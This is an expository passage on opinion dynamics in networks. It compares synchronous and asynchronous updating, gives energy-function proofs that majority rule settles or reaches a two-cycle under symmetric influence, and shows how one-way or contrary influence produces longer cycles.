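# Synchronous and asynchronous belief updating in networks: when opinions converge and when they cycle

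## Agents, opinions and update schedules

Opinion dynamics studies how members of a group change their opinions in response to one another. Its models represent the group as a network of agents, which may be people, committees or computer programs, and give each agent a rule for revising its opinion based on its neighbours' opinions. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, surveyed the main models from several disciplines and described each one by its network, starting opinions, update rule, and whether all agents or only some revise at each step. This last choice can determine whether opinions settle, whether the agents end up agreeing, or whether they repeat the same changes forever.

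### Network, profile, rule and schedule

Suppose some friends are choosing a restaurant by text message. Each currently favours one place and pays attention to messages from certain others. The friends are the agents, and the network records who listens to whom. Listening need not be mutual, so Ana may follow Ben's suggestions while Ben ignores hers. The opinion profile is the list of everybody's current favourites, written x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for n agents, where xᵢ is the opinion of agent i. An opinion can be a choice between two options (usually written 0 and 1), a number on a scale, or something with more structure, such as a ranking.

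Agent i's next opinion is given by an update rule fᵢ, a function of the current profile that depends only on the opinions of i and the agents i listens to. For example, Ana might back whichever place most of the people she follows prefer, and keep her own choice if there is a tie.

A schedule specifies which agents update at each step. If S(t) is the set of agents who update at step t, then xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(x(t)) for every agent i in S(t), and all other agents keep their opinions. Updating is synchronous when S(t) always contains all the agents, so that each reacts to the others' opinions from the previous step. Under asynchronous updating, only some agents revise at each step, and in the standard form exactly one does. The order may be a fixed rotation, random, or chosen by an imaginary opponent who wants to keep the group from settling. A schedule is fair if every agent gets to update infinitely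 often. Without this condition, a schedule could never reach an agent who wants to change. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) includes fairness in its definition of convergence.

Several fields took up the question of timing separately. Stuart Kauffman's early models of gene regulation, in which each gene is either on or off, updated all genes together, while René Thomas's updated them one at a time. The debate over which schedule is more realistic remains open, according to *Creation of fixed points in block-parallel Boolean automata networks* (Perrot, Sené and Tapin, 2025). The Hopfield network, a model of interacting neurons from 1982, can fall into a cycle when all its neurons update at once, as *Synchronization on the circle* (2009) points out. In computer science, the question arose through self-stabilisation,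 the ability of a network of machines to recover correct behaviour from any starting state, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. Researchers who simulate opinions must also choose a schedule. Synchronous updating takes little computation, but *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports the criticism that people do not normally coordinate when they change their minds.

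### Two agents who copy each other

Ana favours the Thai restaurant (0) and Ben the Italian one (1). Each adopts the other's choice, so Ana's update rule is f₁(x) = x₂ and Ben's is f₂(x) = x₁. If they text at the same moment, Ana switches to Italian and Ben to Thai, and the profile goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The next simultaneous texts return it to (0, 1), so under synchronous updating the profile cycles forever with period two.

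Now suppose they update one at a time. If Ana goes first, she adopts Ben's choice and the profile becomes (1, 1). If Ben goes first, it becomes (0, 0). Either way, they agree after one step and neither has a reason to change again.

The swap continues because the two agents' positions are symmetric and a synchronous step updates both in the same way, so it cannot remove the difference between them. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, give the same explanation for networks of machines that settle when they act in turn but never settle when they act together. Larger groups can also keep swapping. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) covers agents who change their opinion only if everyone they listen to disagrees with them. If every agent in a connected group starts out disagreeing with everyone they listen to, synchronous updating makes them all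 switch at every step, so the disagreement persists.

### The stable profiles are the same under both schedules

A profile x is stable if no agent would change its opinion when its turn came, that is, if fᵢ(x) = xᵢ for every i. For the copying pair, the stable profiles are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A stable profile persists under any schedule, because every agent who updates keeps its opinion. If x is not stable, some agent j has fⱼ(x) ≠ xⱼ. Under synchronous updating, j changes its opinion at the next step. Under a fair asynchronous schedule, j changes when its turn comes, unless another agent has changed first. In both cases the group leaves x.

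So timing affects whether the group reaches a resting place and which one it reaches, but not which resting places exist. Ana and Ben eat Italian if she gives way first and Thai if he does. *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus* (2022) describes a model with the same dependence on order, in which opinions always settle when agents update one at a time.

Perrot and colleagues describe schedules that "create" new fixed points. This does not contradict the argument above, because some agents update several times per period and the paper compares profiles only at the end of each period. In one example, five agents numbered 0 to 4 form a ring in which each agent copies its predecessor and agent 0 copies agent 4. A period has six steps, at which agents {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {0, 4}, {1, 2}, {0, 3} and {1, 4} update in turn. From 00111 the ring passes through 10011, 11001,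 11000, 11100 and 01110 and then returns to 00111. The profile is the same at the end of every period, but it goes through a six-step cycle within each one, and the only stable profiles are still 00000 and 11111.

### Why a synchronous process must settle or cycle

With a deterministic update rule and synchronous updating, the current profile determines the next one and therefore all later ones. If each of n agents chooses among m opinions, there are mⁿ possible profiles. After mⁿ steps the group has gone through mⁿ + 1 profiles, counting the first, so at least one has occurred twice. Whatever followed its first occurrence must also follow its second, so the group eventually either stays at one stable profile or repeats a cycle of two or more.

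The argument guarantees that a repeating pattern eventually appears, but this may take a long time, since thirty agents with two possible opinions have more than a billion profiles. Stronger results hold for particular rules. When influence is mutual, for instance, majority updating never produces a period longer than two. The argument also applies to agents who take turns in a fixed order, because one complete pass can count as one step. *Complexity of limit cycles with block-sequential update schedules in conjunctive networks* (2022) uses this method to convert any such schedule into a synchronous one with a different update rule.

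The argument fails when agents repeatedly average numerical opinions, because there are then infinitely many profiles, and the opinions may approach a limit without reaching it. Numerical opinions do not always lead to infinitely many profiles, though. In *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Koglin, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), agents listen only to others with similar opinions and adopt one of those opinions, such as the median, so no new value appears and the number of profiles stays finite. The argument also fails when agents update in random order, because the same profile can then have different successors.

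### Three grades of guarantee

Because an asynchronous process has many possible futures, the claim that it settles can mean three different things, here from weakest to strongest:

- Some order settles. From every starting profile at least one sequence of updates leads to a stable profile.
- A random order settles with probability one. If chance picks who updates, the probability that the group is still unsettled shrinks to zero as the updates go on.
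- Every fair order settles, even if an opponent picks it.

Devismes and colleagues call these weak, probabilistic and ordinary self-stabilisation, and they compare the scheduler to a friend in the weak case and to an adversary in the ordinary one. In *Multi-Issue Opinion Diffusion under Constraints*, Botan, Grandi and Perrussel (2019) similarly distinguish "asymptotic" termination, where some sequence of updates settles, from "universal" termination, where every sequence of changes ends. The distinction disappears under synchronous updating with a deterministic rule, because only one sequence of updates is possible from each starting profile.

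Three agents in a ring can be certain to agree eventually under random updating, yet cycle forever under a fixed update order. Each holds opinion 0 or 1. Ana copies Carl, Ben copies Ana, and Carl copies Ben. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is the odd one out. If that agent updates, everyone agrees, so there is always a single update that settles the network. If the agent who copies the odd one out updates, those two now agree and the remaining agent becomes the odd one out. If the remaining agent updates, nothing changes. When each update picks an agent at random with probability 1/3, the probability that they still disagree after k updates is (2/3)ᵏ, and agreement takes three updates on average. But if they start from 100 (Ana, Ben, Carl) and update in the order Ben, Ana, Carl, over and over, their opinions go through 110, 010, 011, 001 and 101 and back to 100. They never settle,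 even though each agent updates infinitely often and only one updates at a time.

The random order works here because of a general result. Devismes and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many profiles and, from each one, some order settles the process, then a random order also settles it with probability one. Let L be the largest number of updates that any profile needs under its best order. If each update picks one of n agents uniformly at random, the next L picks follow the best order with probability at least 1/nᴸ. The probability that the process hasn't settled after k blocks of L updates is therefore at most (1 − 1/nᴸ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

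That bound allows extremely long waits, which do occur. Koglin and colleagues found that in their model a well-chosen order needs at most (n − 1)(ℓ − 1) updates, where ℓ is the number of distinct opinions at the start. For some versions of the rule, however, other orders cycle, and a random order can need a number of updates exponential in n with overwhelming probability. Convergence with probability one may therefore be of little use to a group with limited time.

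The theorem also requires that the helpful moves can occur by chance. Devismes and colleagues give an example with two agents in which only simultaneous moves help. Each agent holds opinion 0 or 1 and switches if the other has opinion 0. The only stable profile is (1, 1), which a synchronous step from (0, 0) reaches directly. If the agents update one at a time, (0, 0) leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and from there the pair can only return to (0, 0), so no order of updates reaches (1, 1).

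To show that opinions settle under every update order, researchers usually look for an energy function, a number computed from the profile that no update can raise. If the number falls whenever an opinion changes, and there are finitely many profiles, opinions must eventually stop changing. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026), which studies agents whose opinions are rankings, leaves the search for such a function largely open. Without such a function, random updates may keep changing opinions forever within a set of profiles that contains no stable one.

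Whether a group settles under every fair schedule can also depend on whether simultaneous updates are allowed. The copying pair settles under every fair order of single updates, but always updating simultaneously is also a fair schedule, and under it the pair swaps opinions forever. Jaggard and colleagues proved more generally that if agents ignore their own current opinion and remember only a limited stretch of the past, and the group can come to rest in more than one profile, then some fair schedule prevents it from settling.

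### Settling, agreeing and being right

A group has settled when it has reached a stable profile, and it has reached consensus when all its members hold the same opinion. Either can happen without the other. Suppose six friends form two circles of three, and each listens to the other two in their own circle and to one person in the other. If one circle wants Thai food and the other Italian, majority rule gives each friend two voices for their present choice and one against, so the split is permanent. Now suppose two agents each adopt the opposite of the other's opinion, starting from (0, 0). Under synchronous updating they alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so they agree at every step but never settle.

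A group can end up with no opinion at all. Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues (2026), in *Undecided State Dynamics with Many Opinions*, analyse a process in which each updating agent looks at one agent drawn at random from the whole group, itself included. An agent with an opinion becomes undecided if it sees a different one, and an undecided agent adopts any opinion it sees. Once everybody is undecided, nothing can change, and Cooper and colleagues count this as failure. When n agents start with n different opinions and all update at once, this happens in the first round with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n. It cannot happen when they update one at a time, because the last agent with an opinion cannot see a different one.

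Agents can reach consensus on a wrong opinion. If the Italian restaurant has closed, Ana and Ben will still agree on it whenever Ana updates first. A weaker requirement than correctness is that consensus settles on the opinion that was most popular at the start. Earlier work showed that the undecided-state process very probably meets this requirement if that opinion begins with a large enough lead.

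### Comparing speeds

Up to n agents can change their opinions in a synchronous round, but at most one can in an asynchronous update, so Koglin and colleagues warn against directly comparing the number of rounds with the number of updates. The usual conversion treats n single updates as one round. This is only approximate when agents are picked at random, since some are picked repeatedly before others have had a turn. With 100 agents, it takes about 519 picks on average until everyone has updated at least once.

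For many processes, multiplying the number of synchronous rounds by n gives a good estimate of the number of single updates needed. Cooper and colleagues showed that, unless every agent becomes undecided, the undecided-state process with k opinions reaches consensus in at most about min(k, √n) synchronous rounds or min(kn, n√n) single updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds differ by a factor of exactly n. *Consensus Time in 3-Majority and 2-Choices* (2026) describes this factor as usual for processes with small random fluctuations but unreliable when the fluctuations are large.

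Converting a proof from one update schedule to the other is harder than converting a convergence speed. An earlier analysis of the undecided-state process relied on agents updating one at a time, and Cooper and colleagues needed new methods for the synchronous case. Conversely, the proof of consensus in Gianfelice and Scola's *The consensus problem for opinion dynamics with local average random interactions* (2026) has all communication links change at every step, and it does not seem to extend to links that change one at a time. For the copying pair, no factor converts one speed into the other, because the agents agree after a single update by one of them but never agree under synchronous updating.

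## Majority rule when influence is mutual

Under majority rule, an agent adopts whichever of two opinions most of its neighbours hold. If influence is symmetric, so that Ana counts Ben's opinion as much as he counts hers, agents who update one at a time always stop changing eventually, and agents who all update together either stop or alternate forever between two opinion profiles.

### The weighted majority rule

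The proofs are simplest if the two opinions are +1 and −1. Agent i gives agent j's opinion a weight wᵢⱼ, which is zero if i does not listen to j, and it also has a threshold bᵢ. When its turn comes, it works out its margin,

hᵢ(x) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ,

and adopts +1 if the margin is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the margin is zero, it keeps its current opinion. In plain majority voting every neighbour has weight 1 and every threshold is 0, so the margin is the number of neighbours who hold +1 minus the number who hold −1. A positive threshold makes +1 harder to adopt. Take a worker who joins a strike only if at least seven of her nine closest colleagues have joined. Her threshold is 4, because seven against two gives a sum of 5 and six against three gives only 3. Threshold rules began as a model of the nervous system, and biologists later applied them to genes, as Goles, Montealegre and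 colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical stability of threshold networks over undirected signed graphs*, recount.

Influence is symmetric if wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair of agents. The weights may be negative. A negative weight represents distrust and draws an agent towards the opposite of its neighbour's opinion. The self-weight wᵢᵢ is the weight an agent gives to its own current opinion.

An agent that keeps its opinion in a tie behaves as if it gave that opinion a small extra weight. If all weights and thresholds are whole numbers, so are the margins. An extra self-weight of ½ then settles every tie in favour of the agent's current opinion and never outweighs a margin of 1 or more. Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer (2013), in *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks*, get the same result by cloning the whole network and linking each agent to its own clone and to its neighbours' clones, so that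 every neighbour's opinion counts twice and the agent's own counts once. The proofs below use the extra self-weight of ½ to remove ties.

### Why single updates must stop

In plain majority voting, the energy function is the number of links between agents who disagree. An agent changes its opinion only if more of its neighbours disagree with it than agree. The change turns its disagreeing links into agreeing ones and vice versa, so the total falls by at least one. The number of changes therefore cannot exceed the number of disagreeing links at the start.

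The number of links between agents who disagree is at most n²/4 for n agents, because camps of a and n − a members can have at most a(n − a) links between them. Thirty agents who update one at a time can therefore change their opinions at most 225 times in total. This limit holds for any update order, even one chosen by an opponent. If the order is also fair, the group ends in a stable profile.

Updating in random order cannot take very long either. While the group is unsettled, at least one of the n agents wants to change, so it takes at most n random picks on average to find one. The expected number of picks before the group settles is therefore at most n times the initial number of disagreeing links. By contrast, some of the rules described earlier can take exponentially long to settle in random order.

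For general weights the energy is

E(x) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ.

If agent k changes its opinion, E changes by −2|hₖ| − 2wₖₖ, where hₖ is its margin just before the change. This is negative whenever the self-weight is zero or positive. The result depends on symmetry because k's change affects the terms in E with weights wₖⱼ and those with weights wⱼₖ, while k's margin contains only the wₖⱼ. If the weights are symmetric, a change that reduces k's own disagreement also lowers the energy of the whole group. If they are not, k may reduce its own disagreement but increase that of others by more.

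The condition on self-weights matters because an agent with a negative self-weight is pushed away from its current opinion. If its neighbours stay evenly split, it switches every time it updates. *Dynamics, decision problems and complexity in threshold automata networks*, a set of lecture slides by the mathematician Eric Goles, states the result for updating one agent at a time only when self-weights are not negative.

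### Why synchronous updating ends in a period of one or two

The number of links between disagreeing agents no longer works as an energy function if all agents update at once, because it can increase. Suppose a central agent has three neighbours who listen only to it. The centre holds +1 and the neighbours hold −1, −1 and +1, so two links join disagreeing agents. In a synchronous step, the centre follows the majority to −1, while all three neighbours copy its old opinion, +1. Now all three links join disagreeing agents, and the centre and its neighbours swap opinions at every later step.

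What does fall is the disagreement between each agent's new opinion and its neighbours' previous ones. In the example, the centre's new opinion, −1, differs from the old opinion of one neighbour, and the neighbours' new opinions all match the centre's old one, which makes one mismatch. After the next step there are none. The general version is an energy computed from two successive profiles:

F(t) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢ(t)xⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ bᵢ(xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)).

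To compare F(t+1) with F(t), swap the names i and j in the double sum of F(t). This is the step that needs wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. Both double sums then contain the same factor, Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t), and subtracting gives

F(t+1) − F(t) = −Σᵢ (xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)) hᵢ(x(t)).

Once the extra half vote has removed all ties, agent i's new opinion xᵢ(t+1) has the same sign as its margin hᵢ(x(t)). If i held the same opinion two steps earlier, its term in the change in F is zero; otherwise, the term lowers F by 2|hᵢ(x(t))|. F therefore never rises, and it falls whenever any agent's opinion differs from what it was two steps before. There are only finitely many pairs of profiles, so F must eventually stop falling. From then on x(t+1) = x(t−1), and the group is either in a stable profile or in a cycle of period two.

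Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos published this theorem in 1980. Svatopluk Poljak and Miroslav Sůra found it independently and in 1983 published a version that covers any finite number of opinions. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues, 2011) translates an early proof by Goles and Olivos from French. The proof starts from an existing cycle and defines, for each pair of agents, L(i, j) = wᵢⱼ Σₜ xᵢ(t)(xⱼ(t+1) − xⱼ(t−1)), summed over one full cycle. With symmetric weights, L(i, j) = −L(j, i), so the total over all pairs is zero. But any agent whose opinion has a period of three or more would contribute a negative amount, and the remaining agents contribute nothing, so no such agent can exist.

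The energy proof also gives an upper bound on how long the process can take. In plain majority voting with m links, F(t) is minus the sum of the absolute margins at step t − 1. With the half votes, each absolute margin is at least ½, so F starts at −n/2 or lower. It can never go below −2m − n/2, so it can fall by at most 2m in total. At each step, F falls by at least 1 for every person whose opinion differs from the one they held two steps earlier. The group must therefore reach its final profile or two-cycle within 2m steps.

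### One network in two copies

The synchronous theorem is the single-update theorem applied to a larger network. This network contains an even copy and an odd copy of each agent. Each link between i and j becomes two links of weight wᵢⱼ, one joining i's even copy to j's odd copy and the other joining i's odd copy to j's even copy. An agent's self-weight, including the half vote for ties, becomes a link between its two copies.

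The even copies start with the profile x(0). All the odd copies first update based on the even copies, which gives x(1). All the even copies then update based on the odd ones, which gives x(2), and so on. Because copies on the same side have no links to one another, it makes no difference whether they update together or one at a time. A synchronous process on the original network is therefore equivalent to a process of single updates on the doubled one.

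The doubled network has symmetric weights, so the copies must eventually stop changing. The even copies then hold one fixed profile, and the odd copies hold a fixed profile that may be different. If the two profiles are the same, the original group has settled, and if they differ, it alternates between them. The energy E of the doubled network is exactly F. No copy has a self-weight, so the synchronous theorem holds even if some agents in the original network have negative self-weights. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) uses this reduction from synchronous to single updates for model neurons, and proves that cycles can be exponentially long if the weights are arbitrary.

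Doubling also shows why two-cycles are common in networks whose agents fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The doubled network then splits into two parts connected only by the weak half-vote links. Each part can reach agreement on a different opinion, and the original agents then switch between the two opinions at every step.

### Four agents in a ring

Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana sit around a table, and each listens to the two people next to them. Their opinions are +, −, + and −. Each disagrees with both neighbours, so under synchronous updating all four switch, giving −, +, − and +, and then switch back at the next step. The four disagreeing links remain after every step, and F does not change. In the doubled network, one part contains only + and the other only −.

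Suppose instead that they update one at a time and Ana goes first. She adopts −, which gives − − + −. Ben and Dana now each have one neighbour of each opinion, so they keep −. Only Carl still wants to change, and once he does, everyone holds −. If Ben had gone first, he would have adopted + and Dana would have followed. Everyone ends up with the first mover's new opinion, whatever order the others update in. The number of links between people who disagree falls from four to two to zero. If the first person is picked at random, each opinion wins half the time.

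This result depends on the convention for ties. Goles and colleagues analysed the same ring for agents who switch when their neighbours are evenly split. The ring starts at − + − +, and Ana, Ben, Dana and Carl update repeatedly in that order. Ana adopts +. Ben and Dana, whose neighbours are now split, both switch to −. Carl keeps −, and on her next turn Ana goes back to −, so everyone agrees on the opposite of the opinion she first adopted.

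Other orders never settle under this convention. If the agents start from − − + − and update in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, Dana, the first pass leads to − + − −, the second to + − − +, and the third back to the start. Kuhlman and colleagues proved that a ring of n agents has a cycle of n − 1 passes under this rule, so taking turns can produce longer cycles than synchronous updating, which still has no period longer than two. Switching at ties amounts to having a negative self-weight, so these cycles show that the condition on single updates is necessary.

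### How long settling takes

Frischknecht and colleagues compared worst-case settling times under different update orders. When agents took turns, the researchers counted only actual changes of opinion. They allowed only one agent to change at a time because an opponent who could choose whole groups to update together could delay settling indefinitely.

When an opponent picks the order, the number of changes can grow in proportion to n², so the bound from counting disagreeing links is tight up to a constant factor. In one example, the opponent starts with agent 0, then picks 1 and 0, then 2, 0 and 1. Each later phase adds one new agent, followed by all the earlier ones in the reverse of their previous order. The network is built so that each change removes exactly one disagreeing link, so the energy falls as slowly as possible. After n/3 phases there have been about n²/18 changes, or roughly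 550 for a hundred agents.

A helpful scheduler needs at most 2n changes. It first picks only agents who want to change from blue to red, until there are none left, and then only agents who want to change from red to blue. Each agent changes at most once in each phase. Every change in the second phase gives the blue agents more support, so none of them starts wanting to turn red. Some groups need a number of changes proportional to n. For example, if everyone listens to everyone else and slightly fewer than half are red, every red agent has to change.

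The synchronous case was harder to resolve. Long chains of agents who change one after another take a number of rounds proportional to n, and most researchers seem to have believed that no network could take much longer. Frischknecht and colleagues constructed networks that need at least on the order of n²/(log log n)² rounds, which almost matches the upper bound of order n².

The simpler network built by Frischknecht and colleagues takes about n^(3/2) rounds. In it, a chain of about k² agents changes from blue to red, one agent per round. A device of 2k + 3 agents, which they call a transistor, drives this change through about k² links. The last agent in the chain to change helps to trigger the next transistor, which holds the opposite opinion and changes the whole chain back. An opposite-coloured copy of the network supplies the triggers with the right colour. With k transistors the chain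 changes k times, so a network of about k² agents runs for about k³ rounds. Frischknecht and colleagues reach nearly n² rounds by using the same method to restart the whole network repeatedly. In their simulation of such a network, 5,518 agents took 45,985 rounds.

These are worst cases, and many networks settle faster. *Majority dynamics on finite trees* (Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii, 2025) gives the exact worst-case time for every finite tree, a network whose links never form a loop. If the tree branches regularly with three links per agent and the starting opinions are random, it very likely settles in a time between a quarter and a third of its diameter, the longest distance between two agents.

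Even when a group is known to settle or alternate, it can be hard to predict which opinion a particular agent will hold. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026), in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete*, studied agents on a square grid whose opposite edges join up, each influenced by its four nearest neighbours. On an n × n grid, synchronous updating reaches its final pattern in at most order n² steps, so a computer can find the answer by simulating those steps. They proved that using many processors in parallel cannot make this much faster, unless the same is true of every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently. Cristopher Moore had conjectured the opposite in 1997. The proof builds logic circuits out of starting opinions. A signal that reaches an agent on schedule represents "true" and one that arrives two steps later represents "false", which allows two signals to cross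 on a flat grid without mixing. When one randomly chosen agent updates at a time on the same grid, a fast parallel method can answer the easier question of whether a given agent has any chance of changing its opinion.

A group can also settle quickly without agreeing. In *Convergence, Unanimity and Disagreement in Majority Dynamics on Unimodular Graphs*, Benjamini, Chan and colleagues analysed synchronous updating from random starting opinions. If each pair of the n agents is linked with probability at least some constant times 1/√n, the probability that everyone holds the initial majority opinion after four steps stays above a fixed positive level however large n is. If each agent instead has four neighbours chosen at random, disagreement almost certainly lasts forever.

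### Networks without two-cycles

Enough self-weight prevents two-cycles. When several agents change at once, the one-profile energy E changes by

−2 Σ |hᵢ| − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ,

where the first sum covers the agents who change, and yᵢ is the new opinion of an agent who changes and 0 for everyone else. The double sum measures how the simultaneous changes interfere with one another. For Ana and Ben copying each other, the first part is −4 and the second is +4, so the energy stays the same and they can go on swapping. If the weights are such that the double sum is never negative, E falls at every change and the group must settle. This is the case, for example, if each agent's self-weight is at least as large as the total size of the weights it gives to others.

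Such stubbornness is often more than the group needs. For weights of +1 (trust) and −1 (distrust), Goles and colleagues define the stability index of a network as

S = 2m − n − d⁺ + d⁻ − 4ρ,

where m is the number of links between different agents, and d⁺ and d⁻ are the numbers of agents with self-weight +1 and −1. To define ρ, call a link supportive if it encourages the two agents to keep their opinions, because they trust each other and agree or distrust each other and disagree. Then ρ is the smallest number of supportive links that any profile can have.

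The formula comes from the case where all agents switch at the same time under plain majority voting. Each agent must then have at least one more opposing link than supportive ones, counting a self-weight of +1 as support and one of −1 as opposition. Summing this requirement over all n agents counts each link twice. Since at least ρ links are supportive and at most m − ρ are opposing, the sum gives 2(2ρ − m) + d⁺ − d⁻ ≤ −n, which is equivalent to S ≥ 0.

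In a two-cycle where only some agents switch, the others act as a fixed addition to the switching agents' thresholds. A threshold cannot make switching easier in both directions, so the network formed by the switching agents alone must also have S ≥ 0. Hence if S is negative for the whole network and for every smaller network obtained by removing agents, synchronous updating always ends in a stable profile, whatever the thresholds. Goles and colleagues prove the same result from the proposition that E never rises under synchronous updating. That proposition fails for the centre and its three neighbours, but the argument above does not use it.

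They also proved the converse, that if the index of any of these networks is zero or positive, a two-cycle exists for some choice of thresholds. Two agents who trust each other and have no self-weight have an index of 0, so any network that contains such a pair can alternate for some thresholds, though not necessarily under plain majority voting. The test can be difficult to apply to large networks because computing ρ is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

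Suppose that every agent counts its own opinion as one vote, so that d⁺ = n. The index of a tree is then 2m − 2n, which is negative because a tree has fewer links than agents. The centre and three neighbours from the earlier example, who swapped opinions forever, now settle. A group in which everyone listens to everyone has an index of −n if n is even and −(n + 1) if n is odd, so it settles as well. But the four friends in a ring have an index of 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, and counting their own opinions does not stop them from switching together.

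Distrust can break a cycle or create one. If two neighbours in the ring start to distrust each other, ρ rises from 0 to 1 and the index falls to −4. The indices of all the smaller networks are also negative, so the ring can no longer alternate, whatever the thresholds. With three agents who all trust one another and count their own opinions, the index is −4. If they all distrust one another instead, the index is 0, and when all three hold the same opinion they keep switching together. If they take turns updating, the first switches its opinion and the other two then face a tie, so the group settles on a two-to-one split.

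### Infinite networks

The period-two theorem can fail in an infinite network, because the total energy may be infinite and the argument that it cannot fall forever no longer applies. Consider an infinite tree in which every agent has three neighbours, with one agent chosen as the root. Every other agent has one neighbour nearer the root and two farther away. Let all agents at distance r start with the same opinion aᵣ. At each synchronous step, every agent adopts the opinion of the next level out, so the root holds a₁, then a₂, then a₃, and so on. If that sequence never becomes periodic, no agent's opinion does either.

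Moran (1995) proved in *On the period-two-property of the majority operator in infinite graphs* that cycles of profiles in an infinite network still cannot have a period longer than two if no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours and the number of agents within distance r of a given agent grows more slowly than exponentially in r. Later work showed that, under the same conditions, each agent's opinion eventually stays fixed or alternates, even if the profile as a whole never repeats.

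Tamuz and Tessler (2013), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, repaired the energy argument by giving links less weight the farther they are from a chosen agent, which keeps the total finite. If nobody has more than d neighbours, and nᵣ is the number of agents at distance r, the number of times that the chosen agent's opinion differs from its opinion two steps earlier is at most

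d · (d+1)/(d−1) · Σᵣ nᵣ ((d−1)/(d+1))ʳ.

This comes to 12 on an infinite line and 106 on an infinite square grid. If the agents update one at a time instead, each agent's opinion eventually stops changing under the same condition on growth. The network as a whole may still never settle, because at any given time there may be more distant agents whose opinions have yet to stop changing.

Starting profiles like the one on the tree are rare. Benjamini and colleagues showed that if each agent on such a tree chooses its starting opinion by a coin toss, every opinion almost surely ends up fixed or alternating. In expectation, the opinion of an agent with d neighbours differs from its opinion two steps earlier at most 2d times. The proof uses a version of F that averages over the random opinions instead of summing over the agents, and it also covers many other networks that look the same from every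 agent's position.

Random starting opinions do not always lead agents to periodic behaviour. Benjamini and colleagues also describe a network made of levels, each about twice as large as the one before, in which agents listen to their own level and the two adjacent ones. The next level out always outvotes the other two, so the innermost agent keeps receiving new random opinions from farther and farther away and never becomes periodic. This network has no limit on how many neighbours an agent can have. Benjamini and colleagues conjecture that whenever there is such a limit, random starting opinions almost surely lead every agent to a period of at most two.

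## One-way and contrary influence

Both energy proofs for majority rule require influence to be symmetric, and often it isn't. Readers follow a columnist who has never heard of them, and a teenager may want to differ from a parent who wants to agree. Without symmetry, groups that update synchronously can cycle with any period, and updating one at a time no longer guarantees that opinions settle.

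### Where the energy proofs break

An agent's margin doesn't depend on the agents who listen to it, so when influence isn't symmetric, a change that brings the agent closer to those it listens to can raise the group's energy E. If Ana disagrees with the one person she follows and agrees with her two followers, changing her mind gains one agreement and loses two.

The synchronous proof fails too. If each of three agents in a one-way ring copies the one before it, the two-profile energy F drops to its minimum, −3, at the first step and stays there. In a symmetric network, a constant F means that everyone holds the same opinion as two steps before. This doesn't follow in the ring, where opinions can keep changing while F stays constant.

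### Three agents who copy in a ring

In the earlier ring, Ben copies Ana, Carl copies Ben and Ana copies Carl. If they again start from (1, 0, 0) and update synchronously, the profile becomes (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 0), so the single 1 moves round the ring forever.

A ring of n agents can cycle with period n in the same way, so the limit of two from the symmetric case no longer applies. A network of separate rings can have a much longer period. For example, six rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 agents, each starting with a single 1, contain 41 agents in total and return to their starting profile only after 30,030 steps.

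If the three update one at a time in the order Ben, Carl, Ana, they reach consensus in one sweep, because Ben adopts Ana's 1, Carl adopts it from Ben, and Ana already agrees with Carl. If the order is Carl, Ben, Ana, they enter the endless cycle described earlier for this ring, and the profile at the end of each sweep alternates between (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

The difference lies in the number of early agents, meaning those that update before the agent they copy. An early agent copies the opinion its source held before the sweep, while any other agent copies its source's new opinion. After one sweep, the ring therefore consists of as many blocks as there are early agents, and everyone within a block agrees. In each later sweep, every block takes the previous opinion of the block it copies, so a ring with k early agents then behaves like a synchronous ring of k agents.

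In the order Ben, Carl, Ana, only Ben is early, so there is one block and the group reaches consensus. In the order Carl, Ben, Ana, both Carl and Ben are early, so there are two blocks, Ben on his own and Carl with Ana. The two blocks swap opinions like the copying pair.

So updating one at a time doesn't guarantee that opinions settle. On this ring, they settle if the order follows the influence or is random, as shown earlier. For ten agents, only 10 of the 3,628,800 possible fixed orders follow the influence all the way round, with a single early agent. Under any other fixed order, some starting profiles never settle.

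### Distrust and the existence of stable profiles

The copying ring has stable profiles, but Noga Alon's *Asynchronous threshold networks* (1985) gives an example that has none. An odd number of agents form a one-way ring with negative weights, so each adopts the opposite of its predecessor's opinion. In a stable profile, opinions would have to alternate all the way round the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of agents. The group therefore never settles under any schedule. With three agents, synchronous updating leads from (1, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) back to the start. If they update one at a time, at least one agent always wants to change.

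Alon proved that if all weights are positive, then from any starting profile some order of single updates leads to a stable profile without any agent changing its opinion more than once.

A weaker version follows from the two-phase order described for mutual influence, in which agents first change only from 0 to 1 and then only from 1 to 0. This order works whenever extra support for an opinion never turns an agent against it, even if influence is not symmetric. One-way networks therefore also settle under it, with at most two changes per agent.

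To save the extra change, the scheduler must leave out of the first phase anyone who would later change back. Call a set of agents with opinion 0 safe if they can change to 1 one after another, each wanting to when its turn comes, and none of them wants to change back during the second phase. The scheduler picks a safe set that is as large as possible and runs both phases with it. Each agent then changes at most once, and the result is stable:

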